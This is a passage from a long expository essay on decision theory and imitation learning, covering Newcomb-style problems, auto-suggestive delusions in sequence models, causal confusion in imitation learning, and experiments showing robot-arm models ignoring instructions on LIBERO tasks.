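A causal decision theorist refuses because paying now can't bring her the $10,000. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, since she already knows that the coin landed tails and paying would not be evidence of anything better. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that both refuse and that an updateless agent pays. A functional agent also pays under MacDermott and colleagues' formula. If its rule is to pay when asked, it gains $10,000 on heads, and the formula still gives heads a probability of one half although the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

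This is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 beside a million. The agent with the transparent boxes at least goes home rich.

### Selecting an action without serving as evidence

An agent that evaluates policies in this way might seem to ignore what it perceives. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) illustrates this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by his earlier expectations, but he should obviously take the hummus.

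Abram Demski replies in a comment on the essay that, even by those earlier expectations, the best policy is to take whichever sandwich tastes better, which beats taking avocado no matter what. The tasting still determines which sandwich he takes, but he did not have to update on it to see that the policy was good.

Ordinarily, a percept affects a rational agent's choice in two ways. It selects a row of the policy table, and it rules out some outcomes, which the agent can ignore when filling in that row. If the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, the percept still selects the row and so still causes the action. But the agent fills in the row by considering every outcome, including those the percept would rule out.

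At the roadside, both methods give the same policy, because the entry for a "clear" reading affects only what happens when the sensor reads "clear". That is why we could choose row by row in the proof of Good's theorem. With the transparent boxes, though, the entry for a full box affects how often the agent sees a full box, and in counterfactual mugging, the entry for tails affects the payoff on heads. In such cases, the best policy can contain an entry that is not the best action for its own row.

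The agent that always takes both boxes fails a test for a perception-action link, even though it does the best thing given what it sees. It would take both whether we showed it a full box or an empty one. The agent with the best policy passes the test because it takes one box when it sees a full box and both when it sees an empty one. This dependence on its percept earns it only $10 more on average than always taking one box.

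An agent that refuses to update on a percept also doesn't have to pay everyone who can make predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who finds out whether an agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and he predicts that the agent will pay, or there are termites and he predicts that it won't. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Agents that would pay lose an average of $10,000 to termites and $990 to the blackmailer, while agents that would refuse lose only the $10,000. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

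### Acting and observing in turn

These problems involve a single choice, but most artificial agents act repeatedly. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers agents that alternate between acting and observing. The environment has a hidden state that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full.

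"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" presents two ways to extend evidential decision theory. An action-evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state only on the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent also updates on what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

Everitt and colleagues prove that this distinction makes no difference for causal decision theory, because intervening on a future action provides no evidence about the hidden state. Planning many steps ahead is therefore not enough to make a causal agent leave the $1,000. The agent would also have to treat the predictor's forecast as depending on its own decision rule and stop updating on what it sees.

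In one example, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose it initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that looking is not evidence about the contents. Either kind of evidential agent would take both boxes after looking. The action-evidential agent therefore expects $501,000 from looking, the average of $1,001,000 and $1,000. The policy-evidential agent also treats its later choice of both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty, so it expects only $11,000 from looking. Both expect $990,000 if they don't look, so neither looks. A causal agent is indifferent between looking and not looking, because it will take both boxes either way.

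Evidential agents would thus pay to avoid free information, which Yudkowsky and Soares count against evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a benchmark question for language models about a similar choice, whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces the transparent boxes.

Everitt and colleagues also let the agent buy a contract for $300,000 that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. With the contract, taking both is worth $1,000 less than taking one. A causal agent will buy the contract before the predictor makes its forecast, because buying it can still affect the forecast, but won't buy it afterward. If it buys the contract, it averages $690,000, while an evidential agent takes one box without a contract and averages $990,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) observes that if the predictor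 works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent has no reason to commit itself at any later time.

Evidential agents do worse when the correlation doesn't come from a predictor. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people ill and makes them want to stroke cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but it is evidence of having the parasite, so an evidential agent leaves the kitten alone. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A causal agent sees the doctor and strokes any kitten it meets, while an action-evidential agent sees the doctor but wouldn't stroke a kitten. A policy-evidential agent does neither, because it takes its policy of not stroking kittens as evidence that it is healthy.

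Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents obtain. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer, because causal agents get less utility in the problem with the boxes and evidential agents get less in the problem with the kitten.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz (2018) argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which agents do better depends on how we measure success. Among people who see the million, and among people who see an empty box, those who take both boxes leave with more. Agents who follow functional decision theory do better only if we also count how often they get to see the million. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building a successful agent should take this into account, but he denies that it shows what someone should do once the boxes are in front of her. He thinks a person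 who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should pay, even if blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

MacAskill makes a similar objection. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in 10²⁴ planted the bomb because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. If it had predicted left, it would not have planted a bomb. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes the left box, because if its procedure gave that answer, there would almost certainly be no bomb. He thinks this violates a basic constraint on decision theories, which is that an agent certain of each action's outcome should choose the action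 with the best one.

Demski compares this complaint to a gambler's regret after losing a bet at excellent odds. Before the prediction, the policy of going left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while going right almost certainly costs $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than about $10²⁶. The comparison is inexact because this agent can still avoid the bomb by going right, while a gambler can't take back a lost bet.

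MacAskill instead assesses acts and agents separately. On his view, taking both boxes can be the right act, even though the right kind of agent to be is one that would take only the large box. This explains all the averages above without calling the sacrifice rational. But Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange for a theory of rational choice to advise agents to stop following it. A causal decision theorist who expected to face transparent boxes next week would want to change now into someone who leaves the $1,000.

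Other objections concern whether the theory is well defined. A functional agent has to suppose that its decision function gives an output that it mathematically does not give. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what the agent should expect then. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. If a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, it could be computing a different function, or people there could use the sign to mean "positive". He adds that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. That predictor does not model the agent's reasoning, so a functional agent would presumably take both boxes.

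Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Demski agrees that the problem is serious, but argues that every theory faces a version of it when an agent can work out what it will do. He also doubts that we should want an agent to take one box when the prediction rests on something as crude as nationality. These objections are weaker against the simpler advice to choose the policy with the best average result. For the transparent boxes and the coin, we can calculate that average from the probabilities in the story, without supposing anything impossible.

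### Agents that others can copy

A predictor only slightly better than chance can create a conflict. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that, in Newcomb's original problem, taking one box has the higher conditional expectation whenever the agent's choice shifts the probability of a full box by more than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. That ratio is 0.001, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

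Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that statistical patterns could be enough to predict people today with useful accuracy, and that people facing such a prediction should take both boxes. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, so the person choosing couldn't tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the original's box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. Even a causal decision theorist should then take one box, provided that she cares about the original's money. Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, points out that a simulation that cared only about itself would not have this reason to take one box.

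Software is much easier to predict than people. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents may be able to copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent in a simulated Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reads the agent's policy with varying accuracy. The agent consistently found the policy with the highest average reward.

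Standard theories of rational agents leave out such possibilities because they treat the agent as separate from its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controller. An embedded agent is instead part of the environment it acts on. It is smaller than that environment and made of the same kind of parts, so the environment may contain copies of it or reliable predictions of what it will do.

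An embedded agent can also have trouble evaluating its options without a predictor. Suppose a program that has access to its own code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what would follow from each choice, and takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it found such a proof, it would not take the $10, so it would be true that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, because in logic a conditional with a false first part is always true. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that the program can prove it. If the program searches for long enough, it takes the $5.

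An agent that evaluates actions by conditional probability has a related problem if it is certain it won't take the $10, because it has to divide by zero to calculate what it would get if it did. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. These agents reason as evidential decision theory recommends, because their own actions give them evidence about the environment, including the other agents in it.

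## An imitator that treats its own actions as evidence

In Newcomb's problem the agent and the predictor are separate, but engineers can also build an agent out of a predictor. A program that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move can play chess by making that move. Such an agent can go wrong when the person it imitates acts on information it lacks, because it may then treat its own guesses as if they were informed choices.

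### Which box holds the prize?

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. A demonstrator knows where it is and picks the right box 90% of the time. An imitator has watched many demonstrations, but this time it doesn't know where the prize is. It has seen the demonstrator pick each box equally often, so it chooses at random and picks A.

Someone who watches the demonstrator pick A should reason by Bayes' rule:

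P(prize in A | picks A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The imitator makes a mistake if it applies this formula to its own pick, because it would have picked A with probability 0.5 wherever the prize was. Treating the pick as an intervention puts that figure in place of the demonstrator's 0.9 and 0.1:

P(prize in A | do(picks A)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

So the imitator should still give each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Even an evidential decision theorist would agree, since a random pick is no evidence of where the prize is. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an extreme version in which the demonstrator never errs and the other box contains a frog. An imitator that treats its own pick as evidence is then certain it will get the prize, whichever box it picks.

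The mistake can affect what the imitator does next. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and the imitator can give up 2 points to look inside box A before it opens either box. Looking guarantees the prize, and opening A without looking wins it half the time, so looking is worth 5 points. An imitator that is 90% sure the prize is in box A values looking at only 1 point, so it declines.

One of the imitator's inputs, the record of its own pick, causes it to refuse to pay for the look. If an engineer erased the record, the imitator would go back to 50% and pay. The mechanism also works the same way every time, so the imitator has neither the timer-driven car's problem nor the overheated robot's. The refusal is still irrational, because the imitator mistakes the direction of causation. The prize's location caused the demonstrator's pick but had no effect on the imitator's. A sound causal link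 between percept and action is therefore not enough to make the action rational.

### Condition on observations, intervene on actions

The general rule is that an agent should update its beliefs on what it observes but treat its own past actions as interventions. Ortega and Braun (2008) derive this rule in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* for a designer who doesn't know which environment her agent will face. She has a list of possible environments, with a probability P(m) and an expert policy for each environment m. She wants a single agent that behaves as much like the right expert as possible, whichever environment it meets.

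Ortega and Braun measure the gap between the agent and the expert by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to record events with a code based on the wrong probabilities. At each step, the part of the gap that the designer can change has the form

−Σ p(x) log q(x),

where q is the agent's probability for each action or observation x, and p is the average of the probabilities under the different environments, weighted by how likely each environment now seems. This sum is smallest when q equals p, so the best agent is a weighted mixture of the experts.

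It remains to find the weights. If the designer applies Bayes' rule to the whole history, each environment's weight is proportional to P(m) multiplied by the probability of every past action and every past observation in that environment. This agent makes the imitator's mistake. If she treats past actions as interventions, the probabilities of the actions drop out:

weight of m ∝ P(m) × Πₜ P(oₜ | m, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ).

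The actions a₁ to aₜ still appear after the bar, because what an agent sees depends on what it has done. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a statistician who collects a data point and uses her model to simulate the next one. She would never treat the simulated point as data. But if the source then produces a third point that depends on the simulated one, she needs the simulated point to interpret the third, even though it is not itself evidence.

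The resulting agent follows what Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule. It draws an environment at random according to the weights, does what the expert for that environment would do, observes the result and updates the weights. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) relates this rule to a 1933 proposal for drug trials. If one of two drugs has a 70% chance of being the better one, a doctor following the proposal gives it to 70% of the next patients. Ortega and Braun write that such an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it chose to do.

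To apply the rule, the imitator must know the causal order of events. Suppose a helper waits until the imitator has picked a box and then puts the prize in that box 90% of the time. The probabilities for picks and prizes could be the same as in the demonstrations. But here the pick affects where the prize is, so the imitator should be 90% sure of finding it.

The agent also doesn't always end up behaving like the right expert. Suppose two hypotheses about a building agree about the ground floor but differ about the tenth. A robot that keeps switching between experts may never follow one long enough to reach the tenth floor and learn which hypothesis is true. Ortega and Braun prove convergence only under conditions that exclude such problems.

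This agent is also not ideally rational by Russell and Norvig's definition, because it sometimes takes an action with a lower expected score. Maximising expected utility would avoid this, but the calculation time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The rule about evidence is separate from the agent's random choice of actions, and an agent that maximises expected utility needs it too. Ortega and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning follows the rule automatically, because its models treat the agent's action as an input that determines what will happen, not as an event to explain.

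### Auto-suggestive delusions

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. To make it act, engineers sample an action from its predictions, add the action to the sequence and run the model again to predict what comes next. If the model treats this action as it would treat a demonstrator's, it can take its own output as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call an auto-suggestive delusion.

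They simulate this with a gambling machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that knows these figures, but not which arm is best, starts with a probability of 20% for each. Its belief that arm 3 is best after pulling it once depends on how it treats the pull:

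| Result of pulling arm 3 | Pull treated as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

An imitator that treats its own pull of arm 3 as evidence becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best, even if the arm pays nothing. This is because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best than if it isn't, while the arm is only three times as likely to pay nothing if it isn't the best.

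Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and favoured the best one by the end of each run.

Language models are sequence models that learn mostly from text by people, who often know things the preceding text doesn't reveal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't tell who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a name in that position usually comes from someone who knows who wrote the paper. If the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, it will go on to write as though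 Maxwell were the author.

The delusion disappears if the imitator can see whatever the demonstrator saw. With transparent boxes, for example, it would learn nothing new about the prize from its own pick. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small wherever the observations reveal most of the hidden information.

### Training on the model's own actions

More demonstrations won't correct the delusion, because they would only confirm that prizes tend to be where demonstrators pick. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the imitator act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts watches. After each step, the expert says what they would have done, and training raises the probability the imitator assigns to that answer. If the imitator picks A when the prize is in B, the expert still says "B", so the imitator learns that its own picks don't show where the prize is.

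This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the imitator does. A recording in which the demonstrator picks B doesn't show what would have happened if the demonstrator had picked A. The engineer can't switch to a recording that starts with the demonstrator picking A either, because the prize was probably in A that time.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need an expert if it can train on its own actions and their results. In the imitator's own records, picking A leads to the prize only half the time, so a model trained on them will predict a 50% chance of winning after picking A.

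One experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five were reset at random each time. The demonstrators always knew the whole code. A small model trained on their games learned that the lock opened after a demonstrator set the switches, and it predicted that its own guesses would open the lock too. Further training on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, reduced the gap between its predictions and the true results from 1.39 to 0.18 on the paper's measure. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training corrected its confidence but could not supply the code.

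*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes detecting the problem with pairs of demonstrations made using the same hidden information. If seeing one demonstration helps a model predict the other, the expert probably had information that the model lacks. One test used a frozen lake with an unsafe patch. Experts could always see the patch, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, a plain imitator would have crossed at random, whereas the corrected method rejected the paths across the lake.

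### Expecting to play badly later

An agent made from a predictor can also be wrong about its own future actions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond always wins if they choose diamonds in the other two rounds, and otherwise loses.

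Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart, so two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. If an engineer asks the model to play as a winner would, it will start with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would then choose two more diamonds, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. The model treats an opening diamond as the move of a random player who will probably blunder later. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

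Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects the error. The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any finite game of fixed length where the player sees the full state, if the original players sometimes try every move.

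They also trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. Two rounds of retraining raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Their measure of incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory predicts a decline only in the long run.

### Tests on language models

Several recent experiments show language models giving undue weight to their own output, though none isolates the mistake with the two boxes. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then chose again after receiving advice. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the experimenters hid its first answer, but in only 13.1% when they showed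 it. Seeing its own first answer also made the model more confident, although that answer added no information about the city.

The model was not simply copying the visible answer, because in an easier task it usually corrected a wrong answer that the experimenters had substituted for its own. But when they said that the visible answer came from another model, showing it no longer made a significant difference. The model should have given more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because another model's answer can be real evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models use their earlier answers as a substitute for the evidence behind them. This can make sense for a person who remembers a decision but has forgotten the reasons, whereas the model still had the question in front of it.

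*Who Flips?* (2026) also varied the stated source of a counterargument. Models were more likely to change their answer when they were told they had produced the counterargument in an earlier session than when it was presented anonymously. All seven models showed the effect, which averaged 7.1 percentage points.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues used a task much like the gambling machine. They gave models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared repeatedly. A small Gemma 2 model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, while a larger one did so only 14% of the time. The experimenters wrote the histories, so the small model may have copied the most common word without drawing any conclusion about the buttons. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026)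 discusses delusions alongside a related fault called causal confusion, as when an imitator brakes because the brake light is on.

Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and actions made them explore more, though still not optimally. A model may also learn the right causal relation but fail to use it. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested models in an artificial setting where correlation and causal effect conflict. Xun found that observational evidence in a model's input suppressed the model's use of what it had learned from interventions, and that removing this evidence restored it.

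Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. The models had to look up a number for each word they received and add it to a running total. The researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier answers and measured accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models became. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record had no errors but still got worse when it did. This is closer to the card game than to the two boxes, since a record full of errors is evidence that its author makes errors, and the models continued it by making more.

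Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models aim for success rather than a likely continuation. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, so they may instead have worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

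## A robot arm that reaches for a missing object

Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away its ball of dung. The beetle acts on an assumption that evolution has built into it, presumably that a ball it has picked up will still be there when it reaches the entrance.

Robot arms that learn by imitation can fail in a similar way. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually start with a network that already handles images and text and train it to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. The images and the instruction are both percepts, so either could cause the arm's movements, and an experimenter can change each one separately.

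### Grasping at air

Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model could therefore do well by memorising the training movements.

To check for this, Zhou and colleagues replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it, or swapped the instruction for nonsense. The arm followed nearly the same path every time. With the object gone, it grasped at air where the object had been, and with a nonsense instruction it carried out the usual task. In another demonstration, alphabet soup stood where the salad dressing normally was, and the arm picked up the soup.

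These demonstrations don't tell us how often such things happen. The success rates come from less drastic changes, which always leave the robot with a task it could do. Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' colour or size, reworded the instruction, put the objects in new places, or asked for a different task made up of familiar actions and objects. They tested three models, OpenVLA and the company Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. The team's *LIBERO PRO Webpage* lists the results, which average as follows over the ten tasks in LIBERO's "Goal" group:

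| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects' appearance | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 2% |

After the objects moved, π0.5 did four of the ten tasks almost as well as before and failed the other six every time, a difference its average doesn't show.

Zhou and colleagues call the model's robustness to changes in appearance and wording illusory. A policy that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords that instruction. The other two changes are more informative because they change which movement is right, so a policy that ignores the changed input will fail.

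The camera images still affected how the arms moved, however. Zhou and colleagues also changed the background, which makes no difference to what the arm should do. OpenVLA still succeeded about 97% of the time in the Goal group, but in the "Object" group, where each task is to put a named object in a basket, its success rate dropped from 99% to 0%. The movement therefore depended on something in the image besides the object. *LIBERO-Plus*, a later benchmark, tests seven kinds of change, including the camera's viewpoint, the lighting and noise in the sensors.

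### Braking because the brake light is on

The underlying problem is older than these models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Both receive images of the road and dashboard, but for one network the dashboard is covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes.

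In the recordings, the light is on in almost every image in which the driver is braking. The first network can predict the driver's braking from the light, and its predictions will also be good on recordings that it didn't train on. But on the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light will not brake for a pedestrian. The second network drives better because it can't see the light and has to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

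De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. They produced it in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately on new demonstrations but scored lower when it played.

They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, who gave one network a record of the car's recent positions and withheld it from another. The network with the record predicted the demonstrator's actions better, but it scored 145 for distance driven, compared with 269 for the other network, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

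The two-box imitator in the previous section also misread a correlation in its demonstrations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) traces both mistakes to a hidden common cause. The hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, much as the prize's location influenced the demonstrator's pick. The imitator inferred something false about the world from its own action, whereas the driving network learns to act on the wrong part of its input.

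More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct the driving network, because the light and the braking would occur together in those too. An experimenter could find the true cause by switching the light on or off and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues automate a version of this test. If an image contains n separate features, the expert might be responding to any of 2ⁿ sets of them. They train a single network with random sets of features hidden, so that it can act on any set. They either run it with different sets and keep the one that earns the highest reward, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the sets lead to the most different actions. In two simple control tasks, running the network with different sets found the right features within tens of attempts.

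### Scenes that give away the task

A robot may need its instructions as little as the first driving network needed its view of the pedestrian. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do 24 tabletop tasks without showing it the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that had the instructions.

Lian and colleagues blame the way people collect demonstrations. An operator usually sets up a scene and repeats one task in it, so a cabinet in the image nearly always means that the task is to open the cabinet. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

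I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is the mutual information between the instruction and the action given the image, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero. The demonstrations then contain no evidence that the instruction matters, and a model that learns only to reproduce them can do so without using it. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

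In three of LIBERO's four groups, each scene has only one task, and a model without instructions succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time. In the Goal group, where the same scene can call for several tasks, its success rate fell to 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for a model with instructions. The group has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what the model would get by guessing which one to do.

This experiment shows that a model can succeed in most of LIBERO without instructions, but not that a model given instructions ignores them. Similarly, in the vacuum robot with a backup timer, the sensor caused the suction even though the suction didn't depend on it. To find out which inputs a particular model uses, an experimenter has to change them after training.

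### An image against an instruction

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of about a billion parameters that they had trained on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They kept the instruction and the robot's starting state the same and changed only the image. For each kind of image, they measured how often the arm moved in the instructed direction in 100 cases. A robot that picked one of two opposite directions at random would be right half the time.

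| Image | Movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belongs with the instruction | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The result without an image is hard to interpret, because the model always had images in training and their absence might have confused it. The last row is stronger evidence. If the unfamiliar combination had merely confused the model, the arm should have gone the right way about half the time, but it usually went the way the image suggested. The instruction still had some influence, since the arm followed it in about a third of these cases.

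The image therefore reliably caused the movement. A causal condition that required only some percept to cause the action would be satisfied, even though the arm moved in the opposite direction from the one instructed. The condition has to specify which percept should cause the action.

Lin and colleagues concluded that models need some practice at following instructions without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained the model on the words and movements alone. Mixing this with ordinary training raised the model's average success on real-world tasks to 83.3%, 45 percentage points above a model that had neither kind of preliminary training. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may weight images and words differently.

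### Where the gripper closes

When an object has been moved and the arm reaches for its old place, either the image or the instruction could be causing the error. The familiar scene may trigger the usual movement regardless of the instruction, or the model may associate the object's name with the place where it stood in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish these causes and applied it to six models.

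In one test, researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models first closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, first closed it at the old position in 121 of 200 attempts and on the object in 42.

In the other test, the researchers kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They chose scenes where that object was in a different place than in its own training task. Three models barely responded to the new instruction and went to the location of the scene's usual task, two of them in every attempt and the third in 167 of 200. But π0, a variant called π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 attempts respectively. These three were using the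 instruction to select a location from training rather than to find the object in the image.

Zhang and colleagues found higher success rates on changed tasks than the LIBERO-PRO team had. They measured an average of 29.6% for π0.5, compared with 2% or less in the earlier tables. Both teams found that success fell steeply, but the size of the drop seems to depend partly on how researchers run the test.

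### Two pathways from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models could still locate an object after it had moved. These models split images and text into small units called tokens. Each token draws information from other tokens, weighted by what is called attention. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from π0.5's tokens for the bottle's name to its new location rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, attention from these name tokens was about six times as high for the moved object as for an average part of the image. In the four other models they measured, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times as high.

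So π0.5 seemed to register where the object was, but its arm usually went somewhere else. Attention is only a clue, though, and doesn't show whether information about the object's location failed to reach the arm or reached it and was outweighed by something stronger.

An instruction can affect the arm by two pathways in this model. On what Zhang and colleagues call the grounding pathway, the image tokens take in information from the instruction, and the tokens that produce the movement then read the image tokens. The word "soup" can in this way mark the part of the image where the soup is. On the direct pathway, the movement tokens read the instruction for themselves. The researchers cut one pathway at a time by setting its attention weights to zero, without changing the image or the instruction. They made 200 attempts with moved objects under each condition:

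| Pathway cut | First grasp on the moved object | First grasp at its old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The column for grasps on the moved object leaves out two of the five tasks, in which the object's new place was also another object's old one. This is why there can be more completed tasks than grasps.)

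Cutting the grounding pathway eliminated the grasps on the moved object, so the information on that pathway was already helping to guide the arm. Cutting the direct pathway more than doubled those grasps, so that pathway had been directing the arm back to the old place. With both cut, the instruction couldn't affect the movement, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 attempts. The familiar scene must have been enough to send it there.

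Another test supports this interpretation of the direct pathway. In a task where the instruction was to get orange juice, the researchers let the movement tokens read an instruction for a second object while the image tokens read the original instruction. In 16 of 50 attempts, the gripper closed where the second object had been. It never did so when the movement tokens read the original instruction or no instruction.

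Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a correction that needs no retraining. The model produces a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in ten small steps. At each step, they calculate the adjustment v with both pathways intact and again with each one blocked. The differences give the contribution of the grounding pathway, v_g, and of the direct pathway, v_d. They then use

v + 5v_g − v_d

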